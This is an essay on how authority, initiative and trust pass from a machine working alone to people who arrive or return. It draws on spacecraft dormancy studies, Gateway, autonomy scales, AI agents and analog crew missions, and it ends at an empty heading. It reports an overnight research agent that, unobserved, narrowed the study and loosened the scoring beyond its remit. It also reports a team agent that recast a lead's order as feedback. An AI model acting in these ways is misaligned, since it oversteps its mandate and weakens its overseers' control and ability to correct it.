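# How an AI moves from working alone to working under arriving humans

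## Authority, initiative and trust when a machine stops working alone

Some machines work for hours, weeks or months with nobody present or watching, and then have to take direction from people who arrive or come back. Examples include spacecraft that stand empty between crews and AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and so act over many steps instead of only answering. The stretch without people is the solo phase. It ends at arrival, when a person is present or has returned and can direct the machine. Authority, work and knowledge then have to pass from one party to the other, a process called the handover.

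*Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018), a NASA design study, describes what the ship that carries a crew to Mars must do by itself while the crew works on the surface. For two to three weeks of that time, the Sun is between Earth and Mars, and Earth can barely communicate with the ship. Software runs the ship and detects and handles faults. The crew then leaves the surface and docks with the ship. In an appendix, Stan Love and Jeremy Frank expect the astronauts to reorder planned activities and use supplies in ways that are hard to predict, and they want the software to get the crew's permission before some critical actions. No such ship has flown, so this is engineers' reasoning about an arrival.

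In the other example, from Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, a researcher asks an AI agent why chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, helps on some tests and not on others. The researcher returns the next morning to find that the agent has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. With nobody there to object, it has also cut six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that throws out partly correct answers.

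### What "autonomous" leaves open

Autonomy is the ability to carry on a task without human direction. Authority is the right, recognised by the parties, to make decisions and overrule others, and being autonomous does not by itself give a machine that right. Initiative means acting, proposing or asking without waiting for an instruction. Deference means accepting another party's decision even when one disagrees with it.

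A machine can have a lot of autonomy but little authority or initiative. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can work through sums in the background of an application all day without supervision, so its autonomy is high. But it has almost no authority, and it has no initiative because it never proposes a different sum. A second agent with a browser and many other tools can do far more, but it has less autonomy if it stops for the user's feedback as it works.

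The overnight research run is less clear. The researcher plainly gave the agent permission to run experiments, but probably neither party had settled whether it could also decide what counts as a correct answer. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) say that users commonly state the outcome they want much more explicitly than how authority is divided along the way. A user may authorise an agent to gather information and still expect to make the important decisions.

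### Four questions that arrival raises

Role confusion occurs when the parties have different beliefs about who decides, who acts next or who is responsible. It becomes more likely when a person arrives, because the way the machine worked alone no longer fits once someone else can give orders. The newcomer has to find out who decides, what has happened, who acts next and how far to rely on the machine.

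Confusion over who decides can start with a setting that somebody else controls. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at a large technology company whose teams had taken in an agent that read their chats and documents and could act unasked. The developers had made private messages from the agent opt-in, through a list that each team could configure. But one worker complained about such messages and could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to them. Another compared the agent to an intern with nine people giving it instructions. Because the agent joined existing human teams, these findings apply only by analogy to people joining an AI that has been working alone.

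Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who leave agents running, in some cases for more than 19 hours. All 12 described trouble reconstructing what an agent had chosen and why. One found by accident that the agent had fixed a sample size at 20 when it should have been 2,000.

When it is unclear who acts next, a job can go undone while everyone believes someone is handling it. A worker in Qadri and colleagues' study called this a "bystander effect". Somebody asks for help in a group chat, the agent reacts to the message, and colleagues wrongly assume that a person is dealing with it.

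People can rely on an agent too much or too little. One engineer whom Suh and colleagues interviewed checked that the agent had followed the intended plan, and it had, but an implementation error that affected the result came to light only later. A researcher they also interviewed became less willing to hand over long tasks after a bad experience with decisions he could not see. Trust calibration means matching reliance to how reliable a system is at the task in hand. By that standard, the engineer should have checked more. Whether the researcher became too cautious depends on how often the agent was wrong, which the interviews don't establish.

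### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long tried to settle some of this in advance, with a number. A level of autonomy is a setting that fixes which decisions the machine takes and which the human takes. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In its usual form it has ten steps:

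| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance |
| 2–4 | Offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes the action in time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the human only on request, then only if it sees fit |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

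*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea from the undersea work through the levels of driving automation to AI agents. It uses a five-level version to help decide how strictly an organisation should govern each agent it builds.

One problem with the scale is that it measures different things at different levels. The lower levels grade who chooses the action, but from level 7 up the machine acts regardless, and the levels mainly grade how much it tells the human. These are separate problems for someone who has just arrived, because a person can have full authority over a machine without knowing anything about what it did last night.

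*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single level of automation with a separate level for each of four kinds of work (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). It suggested high levels for the first two and lower levels for decisions and actions where the risk is high. A ship's caretaker software might then collect and interpret every sensor reading unaided but still need a crew member's approval before it seals a hatch.

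Even four numbers combine things that *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates. The first myth in the University of Colorado's list of the seven is that autonomy has one dimension. Self-sufficiency (managing without help) differs from self-directedness (freedom from outside control), and this difference is close to the one between autonomy and authority. The second myth is that autonomy has clearly separated levels.

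An experiment shows that a higher level of autonomy can have drawbacks. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012), 24 students each worked with a software agent in a simulation to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Neither partner could see the other. The experimenters programmed the agent to make no mistakes and to report only when it had finished a task. They varied how much it did on one command, from a single step to the whole job.

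As the agent's autonomy rose, the students found it less demanding to manage but harder to follow. At the top setting it blocked their way into rooms far more often than at any other, and the two partners wasted time holding blocks of the same colour almost only at that setting. When asked which team had performed best, 63 percent chose the setting one below the top, where the human still told the agent which colour to find or deliver. Only 17 percent chose the top. Completion times followed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The students were present throughout, so the experiment compared levels of autonomy but did not test what happens when a human arrives. Still, the agent got in its partner's way even though it made no errors, and the problem was over who should act next.

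Newer scales for AI agents define their levels by the human's role. Feng and colleagues name five levels after what the user does: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They describe the same agent, with the same model, tools and request, at all five levels to show that the developer chooses the level and that it doesn't depend only on what the agent can do. The choice affects what a returning user can do. At the third level, where the user is a consultant, the user may be able to pause the agent and ask for changes but not take direct control.

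Osmani (*Agentic Autonomy Levels*, 2026) thinks a single ladder for coding agents merges the question of how far to let one agent go with the question of how well a person can coordinate many at once. He also observes that an engineer may switch between several levels during one task. This switching matters most when humans arrive, because a level describes only a settled arrangement. An agent can properly run overnight with its user as an observer and work with the same user as a collaborator in the morning, but neither level specifies who makes the switch or what happens to an action already under way.

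### Teammate or tool

People also disagree about whether such a machine should be a colleague or a tool. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) dates the split to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined a symbiosis in which the computer was something like a colleague, while Douglas Engelbart wanted systems that strengthen human intellect and stay under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now sides with Engelbart and rejects the term "teammate" in favour of "supertool".

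The best reason to call an AI agent a tool rather than a teammate is accountability. A tool has a user, who starts it, sets its limits and answers for the result. Qadri and colleagues note that human teams work partly because their members care about their reputations and can feel shame. Software has no such stake, and calling it a teammate blurs who is responsible for what. In one incident from their interviews, an engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking. The agent replied privately that, as a team member, it would prefer to get such feedback out of public view. Both the lead and the colleague who told the story were impressed, but the lead had given an order, and the agent's reply treated it as impolite feedback.

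The strongest argument on the other side comes from *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which concerns military systems and takes the handlers of working animals as its model. The article argues that AI systems are too opaque and unpredictable for anyone to "use" them safely as one uses a hammer, and that handlers should regard the system as a teammate because that attitude keeps them attentive to it. This argument does not depend on machines being anything like people, and the article grants that the systems are not, at least yet, agents in the full sense.

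Evidence also suggests that working with others is a separate skill. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduced a benchmark for it, on which models of nearly equal general capability differ by up to 11 points. Setting a model to reason harder adds at most 5.7 points, and even the strongest models do worse when a teammate doesn't state a need. The benchmark does not test what happens when people join an agent that has been working alone, but its results make it unsafe to assume that an agent that works well alone will also work well with them.

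The two reasons are compatible because one concerns authority and responsibility and the other concerns coordination. People can keep all the authority and responsibility while still expecting the machine to do much of the coordination. One of Qadri and colleagues' interviewees wanted an agent that would challenge people as a good programme manager does, not one that was "really deferential". An agent can take the initiative to raise an objection without having the right to overrule anyone.

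### Why a long absence is different

Much of the research on people and automation assumes that somebody is watching. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), for example, compared four levels of autonomy in a simulated surveillance task in which one person monitored four drones. The experimenters left out level 8 and above of the older scale, the levels at which a machine working alone operates, because they expected a human always to supervise such aircraft in some form. Unlike a supervisor who is present, someone who returns cannot redirect the work as each decision comes up, because the decisions have already been made and later work has been built on them.

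Cars offer a nearer comparison, because there control does change hands. Researchers disagree about whether driver and car should steer together all the time or pass control back and forth (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*). A driver who has to retake the wheel may have only seconds, but has been sitting in the car and can see most of what matters for those seconds through the windscreen. A returning researcher has more time but can see much less of what matters, since finished files do not show which lines of inquiry the agent dropped. The people Suh and colleagues interviewed reported spending from half an hour to more than two hours making sense of a run. Findings about how fast drivers react are therefore a poor guide to how researchers return to a run, because they may not yet know what they need to react to.

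## What changes aboard a spacecraft when its crew arrives

The designers of a ship waiting in Mars orbit know years ahead that people will come back and roughly when, so they can plan what the ship should do before, during and after the arrival. This gives the ship an advantage over an AI agent left running overnight. Badger makes these plans for twelve of the ship's subsystems, assuming the mission spends about 500 days at Mars.

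Most systems on an empty ship keep working as before, so NASA's term for it, "dormant", is slightly misleading. The ship still has to hold its orbit and keep its fluids from freezing, and it may relay messages for the crew on the surface. Life support is the main exception, because no one is aboard to need it, and many of the changes when the crew arrives come from turning it back on.

### How long people can leave the ship alone

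Four measures show how much a system depends on people. The mean time between commands is the average gap between instructions that people planned or could have expected to give, including confirmations of the system's automatic actions. The mean time between interference is the average gap between times people must step in to handle an unforeseen problem, such as a mismatch between the software's model of the ship and the real ship. The mean time between telemetry is how long ground controllers can go without fresh data and still keep adequate track of the system. Time to criticality is the time from the first sign of a fault to serious harm if no human responds.

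The longer these times are, the less the system needs people. Badger compares their present values, mostly from the International Space Station, with what an empty ship at Mars would need. Some of the requirements come from geometry. The ship takes about two hours to circle Mars and spends one of them out of Earth's reach, so every system must work for more than an hour without sending data. While the Sun blocks contact with Earth, only the crew on the surface could respond to an emergency, and only when the ship passes within radio range, so any fault must leave them several hours to act.

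A hull leak affects the ordinary control of cabin pressure, and a fast leak also affects the emergency system for hull breaches.

| Measure | Pressure control, now | Pressure control, empty Mars ship | Hull breach, now | Hull breach, empty Mars ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between commands | Minutes | Weeks to months | Not applicable | Months |
| Time between interference | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | Not applicable | Not applicable |
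| Time between telemetry | Seconds to minutes | Weeks to months | Seconds | Hours |
| Time to criticality | Minutes to hours | Hours | Seconds | Hours |

An air leak can't suffocate anyone while the ship is empty. How long the repair can wait depends on whether the computers in the cabin keep working as the air thins towards a vacuum, and on how much stored gas the ship can spare. Closing the hatches between modules when the crew leaves helps with both, because the leak then drains only one module. Escaping gas also pushes on the ship, so the software has to correct the ship's orientation. A robot might find and patch the hole. If it can't, mission planners could accept the risk of leaving the repair to the crew, who would do it in spacesuits when they return.

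With a crew aboard, the same leak leaves much less time to respond. Badger gives no separate values for a crewed ship at Mars, but its present values come largely from a crewed station, where a hull breach becomes critical in seconds. The crew first get themselves to safety, then isolate the leak, then repair it if they can. An automatic hatch that protected the empty ship could now shut somebody in with the leak, so the software has to keep an escape route open as it closes compartments. The ship also needs enough spare gas to maintain pressure while people get out. The crew can help, though, by tracking down a leak that the pressure sensors can't pinpoint.

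A high carbon dioxide level is dangerous to people but does little to equipment, so in an empty ship it can wait far longer than a leak. The software must still clean the air before the crew returns. The same reading that was a low priority throughout the solo phase can therefore become an emergency when people come aboard.

### Before the hatch opens

The ship does much of the changeover automatically. It has to raise the pressure, restore the oxygen, warm the cabin and filter out gases that materials have given off while the crew was away. The software follows a fixed script to power up each system, check its progress, confirm that it is ready and report the result. Badger expects the script to run the same way every time.

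Preparing a spacecraft for its crew carries risks. The oxygen supply is off during the solo phase partly to reduce the danger of fire, so restoring it makes the ship more flammable while nobody is aboard to fight a fire. The oxygen generator also has hazards that could destroy the habitat, so the software should start such equipment only when people can see its data and send it commands. A ship that has operated largely on its own for months therefore needs remote human supervision again before the crew arrives.

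The crew also need to know whether they can breathe the air, and working sensors may not be enough to tell them. If a fan fails, the air no longer mixes properly, so it could be bad at the other end of the module even when the reading beside the sensor is good. A robot carrying its own sensors could check. Without a valid reading, the crew must assume the air is bad and go in wearing masks or spacesuits. This rule is sensible partly because it doesn't require the crew to judge how far they trust the software.

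The crew may also inherit unfinished work. After a toxic leak, the software could put off cleaning the air until just before the crew arrives, so that someone can change the spent filters. Or a system that lost its backup may have been left that way, at extra risk, until people could fix it. Both are reasonable decisions, but the crew have to know about them. Badger sets a demanding standard: crew and controllers should never have to ask why an autonomous function did what it did. If the software cuts power to a device to save the battery, for example, it should record the reason along with the action.

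### With people aboard

The study's short appendix on arrival describes changes in almost everything the software does. A robotic spacecraft that meets a problem it can't solve can enter a "safe mode", in which it shuts down all but its essential functions, keeps its temperature stable, listens for commands and tries not to lose electrical energy. It can then wait while engineers on Earth find a solution. Love and Frank point out that when a crew is aboard, life support and interior lights are also essential and must stay on even in safe mode. Life support uses a lot of power and produces a lot of heat, so the ship has less margin for managing either.

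More can also go wrong, because more equipment is running and many more of its possible failures would endanger the crew. The software may have to give up other functions to keep the cabin habitable for as long as possible. An emergency response protects the vehicle first while the ship is empty, because the crew will need it to get home, but protects the crew first once they are aboard.

Some automatic responses therefore become dangerous. A system that smothers a fire with carbon dioxide is useful in an empty module but can poison people in an occupied one. Badger says that the ship must block or modify any automatic response that could endanger the crew or cut them off from a safe place. This seems to me the study's clearest case of a problem caused by the arrival itself, because the fire system still works as designed and the mistake is leaving it in the mode for an empty module.

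Daily operations also become less predictable. An empty ship repeats the same routines, which suit scripts, but people breathe and sweat at varying rates, go on spacewalks and receive visiting vehicles. They also stir up dust, the usual cause of false smoke alarms on the space station. False alarms should not occur in an empty ship with little air moving, so the software has good reason to treat every alarm as a fire. After the crew arrives, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire, but someone can go and look.

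Robots can no longer move and work as freely once the crew arrives. Inside the spacecraft they have to keep clear of people, and outside they can't work around the clock if the noise wakes somebody. Badger expects the indoor robots that the crew doesn't need to go into storage. The others usually become less important, because an astronaut can do many of the same jobs.

Love and Frank also say that once the crew arrives, the software should tell them when it changes the state of the ship, offer alternative courses of action with a recommendation, and explain its conclusions. It should accept information and directions from them and predict the results of actions they are considering. It should wait for permission before taking some critical actions. This behavior spans several levels of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, since the software sometimes suggests, sometimes waits for approval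 and sometimes acts and then reports.

The software can't ask permission before every dangerous action, because a fault can turn critical in seconds and the crew may be asleep or incapacitated. Love and Frank list the ability to act at such times as one of the software's advantages, but they don't specify which actions should need approval.

The crew also has to give the ship's computer information during the handover, or much of the benefit of having people aboard would be lost. After a power failure, the computer may no longer have the correct date, which any astronaut can supply. People can also smell an electrical fault, hear a pump starting to fail, or look out of the window to see which way the solar arrays should point.

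### Who commands in which phase

Badger wants designers to list the tasks that the automatic systems can do and record which system may do each one at any given time. The allocation might have to change between crewed and uncrewed phases, or between flight near Earth and orbit around Mars. The study recommends that NASA fund work on how to divide authority regardless of what else it builds, because ground controllers, the crew and the ship's automatic systems will probably share command in different proportions at different stages.

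The design centres on a program called the vehicle systems manager, which coordinates the subsystems and takes over some of the work of ground controllers. It may act alone in some phases and have to pass decisions to the control centre in others. Engineers traditionally decide which applies by time to criticality, and Badger adds that the choice should also depend on the program's confidence in the right response. Some questions remain unsettled, such as whether the program should choose or ask the ground when two plans look equally good but have consequences that are hard to measure.

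Most of that analysis concerns how authority is divided among the ship's own systems and between ship and ground, with much less attention to the crew's share. Love and Frank call the allocation of tasks between people and autonomous systems an open area of study that needs a concrete system and considerable analysis. They also acknowledge that their study stops applying when the crew arrives, so its very detailed plan for the solo phase does not cover the handover of command.

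Gateway, a space station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon, could have been a concrete example of a spacecraft that operates alone until a crew arrives. Crews might have spent as little as six weeks a year aboard. *When the Eyes Don't Have It* (Badger, Hollaway and Taylor, 2020) says that such long periods without a crew complicate the usual practice of keeping a human in the loop and require major changes in how people and automation interact.

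Gateway's version of the program, the Vehicle System Manager, was at the top of a strict hierarchy, with a manager for each module below it and the subsystems below those managers. *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024) lists its four main jobs as running the mission timeline, managing resources, handling faults and controlling the vehicle. The launch version was to concentrate on faults. The final version was to keep the station operating for up to 21 days without help from the ground, even if something broke.

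*Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, by Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, describes a program that must run the station by itself when it is empty and offer several levels of autonomy when a crew is aboard or the ground is in contact. These range from complete autonomy to manual control by the crew. This design applies the dormancy study's idea of redistributing control, but defining the levels doesn't settle who may switch between them.

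Ground controllers can direct the Gateway station without being aboard. Early plans limited their contact with the empty station to eight hours a week. Each contact would have been like a crew's arrival on a small scale, with people returning to a machine that had been operating without them. Gateway's software might have handled far more of these contacts than crew arrivals.

### Tests without a real arrival

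None of the tests of Gateway's software, caretaker robots or simulated habitats included a real crew entering and taking command of a vehicle that had been running itself.

For the Vehicle System Manager, Dabney and colleagues relied heavily on assume-guarantee contracts, in which each part of the system guarantees certain behaviour as long as the other parts meet stated assumptions. A checking program searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a contract, such as two processes that each wait forever for the other. The team also planned simulations with randomly varied conditions, first on desktop models and later on flight-like hardware. Their scenarios included the arrival of a visiting vehicle, but docking a vehicle is a different problem from handing command to the people inside it.

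Contracts of this kind could help with part of that problem, because they could be used to search for cases in which an astronaut's command conflicts with an automatic action. Ordinary testing easily misses such cases. But a contract's reliability depends on its assumptions, and Love and Frank expect a crew to be hard to predict. An early prototype, described in *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management*, dealt with a narrower problem. It detected failures of an engine manoeuvre that happened at different times and for different reasons, and made new plans.

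The closest thing to a test in space came from ISAAC, a NASA project that developed software for robots to help look after spacecraft, mainly when no crew is aboard. It used Astrobees, free-flying robots that live on the International Space Station. In *ISAAC*, Smith, Bualat and colleagues describe a test in which the team fed a falsely high carbon dioxide reading into simulated life-support data. An Astrobee flew to inspect a vent, and image analysis found an object blocking it. In another session, an Astrobee took images from 145 viewpoints over about two and a half hours without needing help from the crew.

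By the end of the project, the robots had taken part in 16 activities on the station. NASA's *Integrated System for Autonomous and Adaptive Caretaking (ISAAC)* reports that two Astrobees surveyed two modules together, using onboard automated planning to coordinate their work. Other parts of the project remained incomplete. The blocked vent was a mock-up, and no robot with arms was available to clear it. Robots moved cargo bags between Gateway and a docked vehicle only in a software demonstration.

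The crew was aboard throughout the carbon dioxide test, even though the Astrobee was rehearsing a job meant for an empty spacecraft. A photograph from the test shows the astronaut Mike Hopkins working in the background. The test is good evidence that a robot can investigate a fault on its own in a real spacecraft, but it doesn't show whether the robot would stop, change its priorities or give way when somebody came back.

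ISAAC was also meant to leave arriving astronauts with fewer chores. Gateway's planners expected each crew to spend three and a half hours a day on tasks besides exercising and using the station for science or other purposes. Smith and colleagues wanted robots to finish some of these tasks before the crew arrived. This would save the crew time, but more of what they found aboard would have been arranged without them.

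Researchers at the Resilient ExtraTerrestrial Habitats Institute (RETHi), based at Purdue University, have studied the transition itself in simulation. In *Space Habitat Dormancy Transitions*, Vaccino, Azimi and colleagues (2023) simulated fires and airlock failures in a model habitat to see how the conditions of a transition affect decisions about a hazard, and to derive design requirements from the results. They argue that rearranging a habitat between its crewed and uncrewed states exposes it to new risks, and that somebody or something must confirm that the interior is livable before people enter.

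A later simulator includes more of the parties who might be in charge. *HabSim-HMS*, by Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues, models a habitat on the Moon with automatic fault management, a control interface for the crew and a ground centre on Earth. The ground centre uses the same interface software as the crew but receives data later. Automatic repairs use up limited supplies that are costly to replace. Researchers could use the simulator to examine what happens if the software uses scarce parts shortly before the arrival of a crew who would have saved them, or if the crew and ground centre act on habitat data that are several seconds or minutes apart.

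Purdue University's *HabSim* describes the aim as finding the best ways to restore a habitat to full working order, particularly as it changes from dormant to crewed. This mostly concerns the habitat's condition. A separate question is whether the arriving crew and the software already running the habitat would agree about who was in command, and answering it would require human participants.

### What became of Gateway

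Gateway would have let researchers study real crew arrivals, but in 2026 NASA shifted its focus to a base on the Moon's surface. In April the agency ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, one of the station's living modules. The project was already badly late. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026), auditors in NASA's inspector general's office estimated that the station would not have been operational until at least 2032.

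Spaceflight Now reports that Northrop Grumman is adapting technology from HALO for three missions called Lunar Infrastructure Demos, which are meant to speed up the development of power, communications, autonomy and other services for the base. The missions might not reuse the Vehicle System Manager, which was to coordinate the individual modules.

The moon base will need some answer to the same problem. NASA plans nearly two dozen uncrewed missions to prepare for astronauts, whom it hopes to land in late 2028, according to *NASA's canceled lunar space station tech will help build the Artemis moon base* (Dinner, 2026). Any equipment from those missions that is still running when the astronauts reach it will already have operated without a crew.

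## How isolated human crews respond when outside direction returns

Researchers have often put people in analog missions, which are simulated space missions on Earth. The crew usually lives in isolation for weeks or months, running much of its own life but still answering to a mission control outside. This puts the crew in roughly the position of a spacecraft that has been running itself, with mission control in the role of the people who come back to direct it.

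| Mission | Crew | Length | How outside direction or contact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-105 (Moscow, 2009) | 6 | 105 days | Mission control set the schedule for ten weeks, then the crew did for five |
| Mars-500 (Moscow, 2010–11) | 6 | 520 days | Contact was delayed from day 54 to day 470, and the crew also went through a simulated total loss of contact |
| HI-SEAS 1 (Hawaii, 2013) | 6 | 4 months | The crew chose when to do its tasks throughout |
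| SIRIUS-19 (Moscow, 2019) | 6 | 120 days | Live calls were possible only in the first and last ten days |
| HERA Campaign 6 (NASA, from 2021) | 4 crews of 4 | 45 days each | The crew's freedom to reschedule grew in three steps |

The closest match to an arrival would be an experiment that gave a crew authority over its work and later took it away. Mars-105 and HERA only ever gave crews more freedom. Mars-500 and SIRIUS-19 restored contact with mission control, but faster communication doesn't by itself give mission control more authority.

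### When a crew takes over its own schedule

In Mars-105, six men lived in a simulator while 18 people outside acted as mission control. Kanas, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *High versus Low Crewmember Autonomy during a 105-day Mars Simulation Mission*, had both groups fill in weekly questionnaires on mood, relations within the group, freedom at work and performance. For ten weeks mission control wrote the schedule and talked to the crew in real time. For the last five weeks the crew planned and revised its own work, with a 40-minute communication delay. The researchers call this a move from low to high autonomy, though the authority the crew gained was over its schedule.

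After it gained more authority, the crew reported better mood and more self-direction, met the mission's goals, and performed about as well overall as before. But the results differed within the crew. Negative mood rose more among the two Europeans than among the four Russians, and the Europeans' scores fell on all four measures of performance while the Russians' rose. Two people are far too few to support any conclusion about nationality. The study's design also makes it impossible to tell what improved the mood, because the new authority, the delay and the final stretch of the mission coincided.

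The mission controllers had a harder time, reporting more anxiety and more confusion about their role. *High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments* (Kanas, Saylor and colleagues, 2010) reports some of the same confusion from pilot studies that added two settings to Mars-105: the Haughton-Mars Project in the Canadian Arctic and NEEMO, a series of NASA missions in an undersea habitat off Florida. Crews were more creative when they planned their own work. An early conference version of the paper also reports that the crew leader became more involved and mission control less.

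*Effects of High vs. Low Autonomy on Space Crewmember Performance* (Saylor, Kanas and colleagues, 2008) compared one NEEMO mission, which had a week of low autonomy and a week of high autonomy, with another, which had two weeks of low autonomy. This helps to separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of being in the second week. The crew with more freedom felt more self-direction and less fatigue. Its controllers on the surface felt less pressure but more confusion about their jobs. The comparison covers only two missions, and Saylor and colleagues call the results preliminary.

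All these experiments took authority away from the controllers, who became less sure what their job was. A crew that had to give back control of the schedule might react the same way, but no crew in these experiments had to do so.

### Crews that report less

Mission control depends on what the crew chooses to report. Gushin, Shved and colleagues (2010), in *Some psychophysiological and behavioral aspects of adaptation to simulated autonomous Mission*, analysed the daily reports that the Mars-105 crew wrote during the five weeks of high autonomy, and measured mood and cortisol, a stress hormone. Two men wrote longer reports and mentioned more needs, and their mood improved and their cortisol was fairly low. Two others wrote shorter reports and mentioned fewer needs while their mood fell and their cortisol rose, so mission control was hearing less from the men who were doing worse.

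*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) followed the six-person crew of SIRIUS-19, a 120-day simulated mission to the Moon. For most of the mission, messages took five minutes to travel each way. The crew's video messages fell from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week at the end, and the crew spoke less often about problems, requests and time. Communication increased only around the simulated landing, in the ninth and tenth weeks. Mission control sent the crew 1,035 text messages, mostly formal instructions, and received 145.

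Live calls became possible again in the last ten days, but there were only 34, lasting 1 hour and 17 minutes in all. In the first ten days there had been 320, lasting 11 hours. The average call took about two minutes in both periods.

The first ten days make a poor baseline, though, because a new crew has many questions. Supolkina and colleagues think the crew needed less help as it mastered its tasks and equipment, and they point out that a simulator needs less technical maintenance than a real station. They also consider mental exhaustion a possible cause. A count of calls can't show whether a crew is competent, tired or withdrawn.

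Individual silences are just as hard to interpret, because someone who never asks for help may still need it. The SIRIUS crew members with medium anxiety made no requests at all, although they shared more than twice as much information as those with low anxiety.

The Russian researchers call the wider pattern "detachment", in which a crew increasingly makes decisions based on its own knowledge and priorities and may resist mission control's recommendations. According to Supolkina and colleagues, the Mars-500 crew reported fewer needs and problems as it made more decisions alone, so mission control sometimes understood the situation too poorly to make effective decisions or give practical advice.

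### Friction with mission control

The six men of Mars-500 answered a short weekly questionnaire about conflicts. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, counted 41 conflicts with mission control and only 8 within the crew. Conflicts with mission control peaked in the month around the simulated Mars landing, and fell from 23 in the first half of the mission to 12 in the second. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that relations improved, because the crew may have had fewer conflicts with mission control by talking to it less.

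Two men reported 85 percent of the conflicts and were also the most stressed and physically exhausted. The man who reported the most had scored lowest on a test of the wish to make a good impression, so some of his crewmates may have had conflicts they didn't report. Depression scores rose a little in the second half of the mission but stayed very low for the crew as a whole, and one man accounted for most of the rise. Basner and colleagues suggest that giving crews more autonomy might reduce conflict with mission control.

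For part of the mission, the crew lost all contact with the outside and had to plan its own days. ESA's *Total isolation for Mars500* says the men organised themselves well and describes the break as "like a holiday from the tight control of every day". Supolkina and colleagues found problems in communication during and after the break. Without prompt answers, each side began to act on assumptions about the other's position instead of current information, and both became less satisfied with their contacts. Both accounts can be true, because a crew may enjoy running its own affairs and still have a worse relationship with mission control afterwards.

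How people outside give directions may also matter. Goemaere, Brenning and colleagues (2018), in *Do astronauts benefit from autonomy?*, surveyed the HI-SEAS 1 crew weekly during the last eight weeks of a simulated stay on Mars, in a dome on a Hawaiian volcano. They define autonomy as the feeling of acting willingly, which they distinguish from independence. A person can follow someone else's advice willingly, or be left alone and still feel under pressure.

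In weeks when crew members felt more of this freedom, they were less inclined to defy instructions and less irritated with the ground team. A rise of one point on the five-point scale went with a fall of about 0.7 points in each. Cooperation with the ground had no significant link to how free the crew felt. Crew members also felt freer in weeks when the ground team seemed to take their wishes into account and put less pressure on them. These are correlations, and an irritated person may find the same message more controlling.

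Week-to-week changes within the same person accounted for about 92 percent of the variation in irritation, but only 23 percent of the variation in defiance, the urge to disregard instructions. Defiance depended mostly on who the person was, so a change of tone from the ground might reduce irritation more than defiance.

All this happened in a crew that already controlled its own timetable. HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy* describes a study better suited to examining how crews respond when outside direction returns. A crew and its ground team would move between low and high crew autonomy during an eight-month mission. The description gives the study's aim and design but no results.

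### Marking the limits in advance

NASA has tried a more explicit division of authority in HERA, a habitat at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. *Promoting Crew Autonomy in a Human Spaceflight Earth Analog Mission through Self-Scheduling*, by Marquez, Shelat and Karasinski, describes a campaign in which crews used scheduling software called Playbook to rearrange their actual working days. A planner in mission control first marked which activities the crew could move. For the first week, the crew could move nothing. For the next eight days, it could reschedule flexible activities, but the planner had to approve the changes. For the last thirty days, it needed no approval, and the planner stepped in only when a change broke a constraint, for example by scheduling two people on the only exercise machine at once.

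Two of the four crews also had software aids. "No-Go Zones" show where on the timeline an activity would break a constraint, and "Suggested Fixes" provide a solution when several activities have to move. Crew members can still schedule an activity in a No-Go Zone, but Playbook marks the violation in red.

*Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6* (Karasinski, Shelat and Marquez, 2025) tested the aids during the middle phase, when each of the 16 participants had to plan one day for the whole crew. Participants with the aids finished 20 percent faster and made 33 percent fewer violations, but neither difference was statistically significant. *Evaluation of self-scheduling exercises completed by analog crewmembers* (Gale, Yashar and colleagues, 2021) found that in earlier HERA exercises, 30 minutes was enough for complex scheduling tasks and crew members worked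 faster as a team than alone.

Crews differed in how much freedom they wanted. In preliminary results from the first two missions, the first crew saw more benefit in making its own schedule, but it seemed to prefer a prescribed timeline and rescheduled less often than the second.

An arrangement like HERA's could make it easier for outside direction to return, because a returning planner can look at the marked violations first without reopening every decision the crew has made. But the campaign only loosened control, and its tests measured how well people scheduled. Whether crews with clear limits are more willing to give decisions back is still unknown.

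### Three reasons a crew might resist

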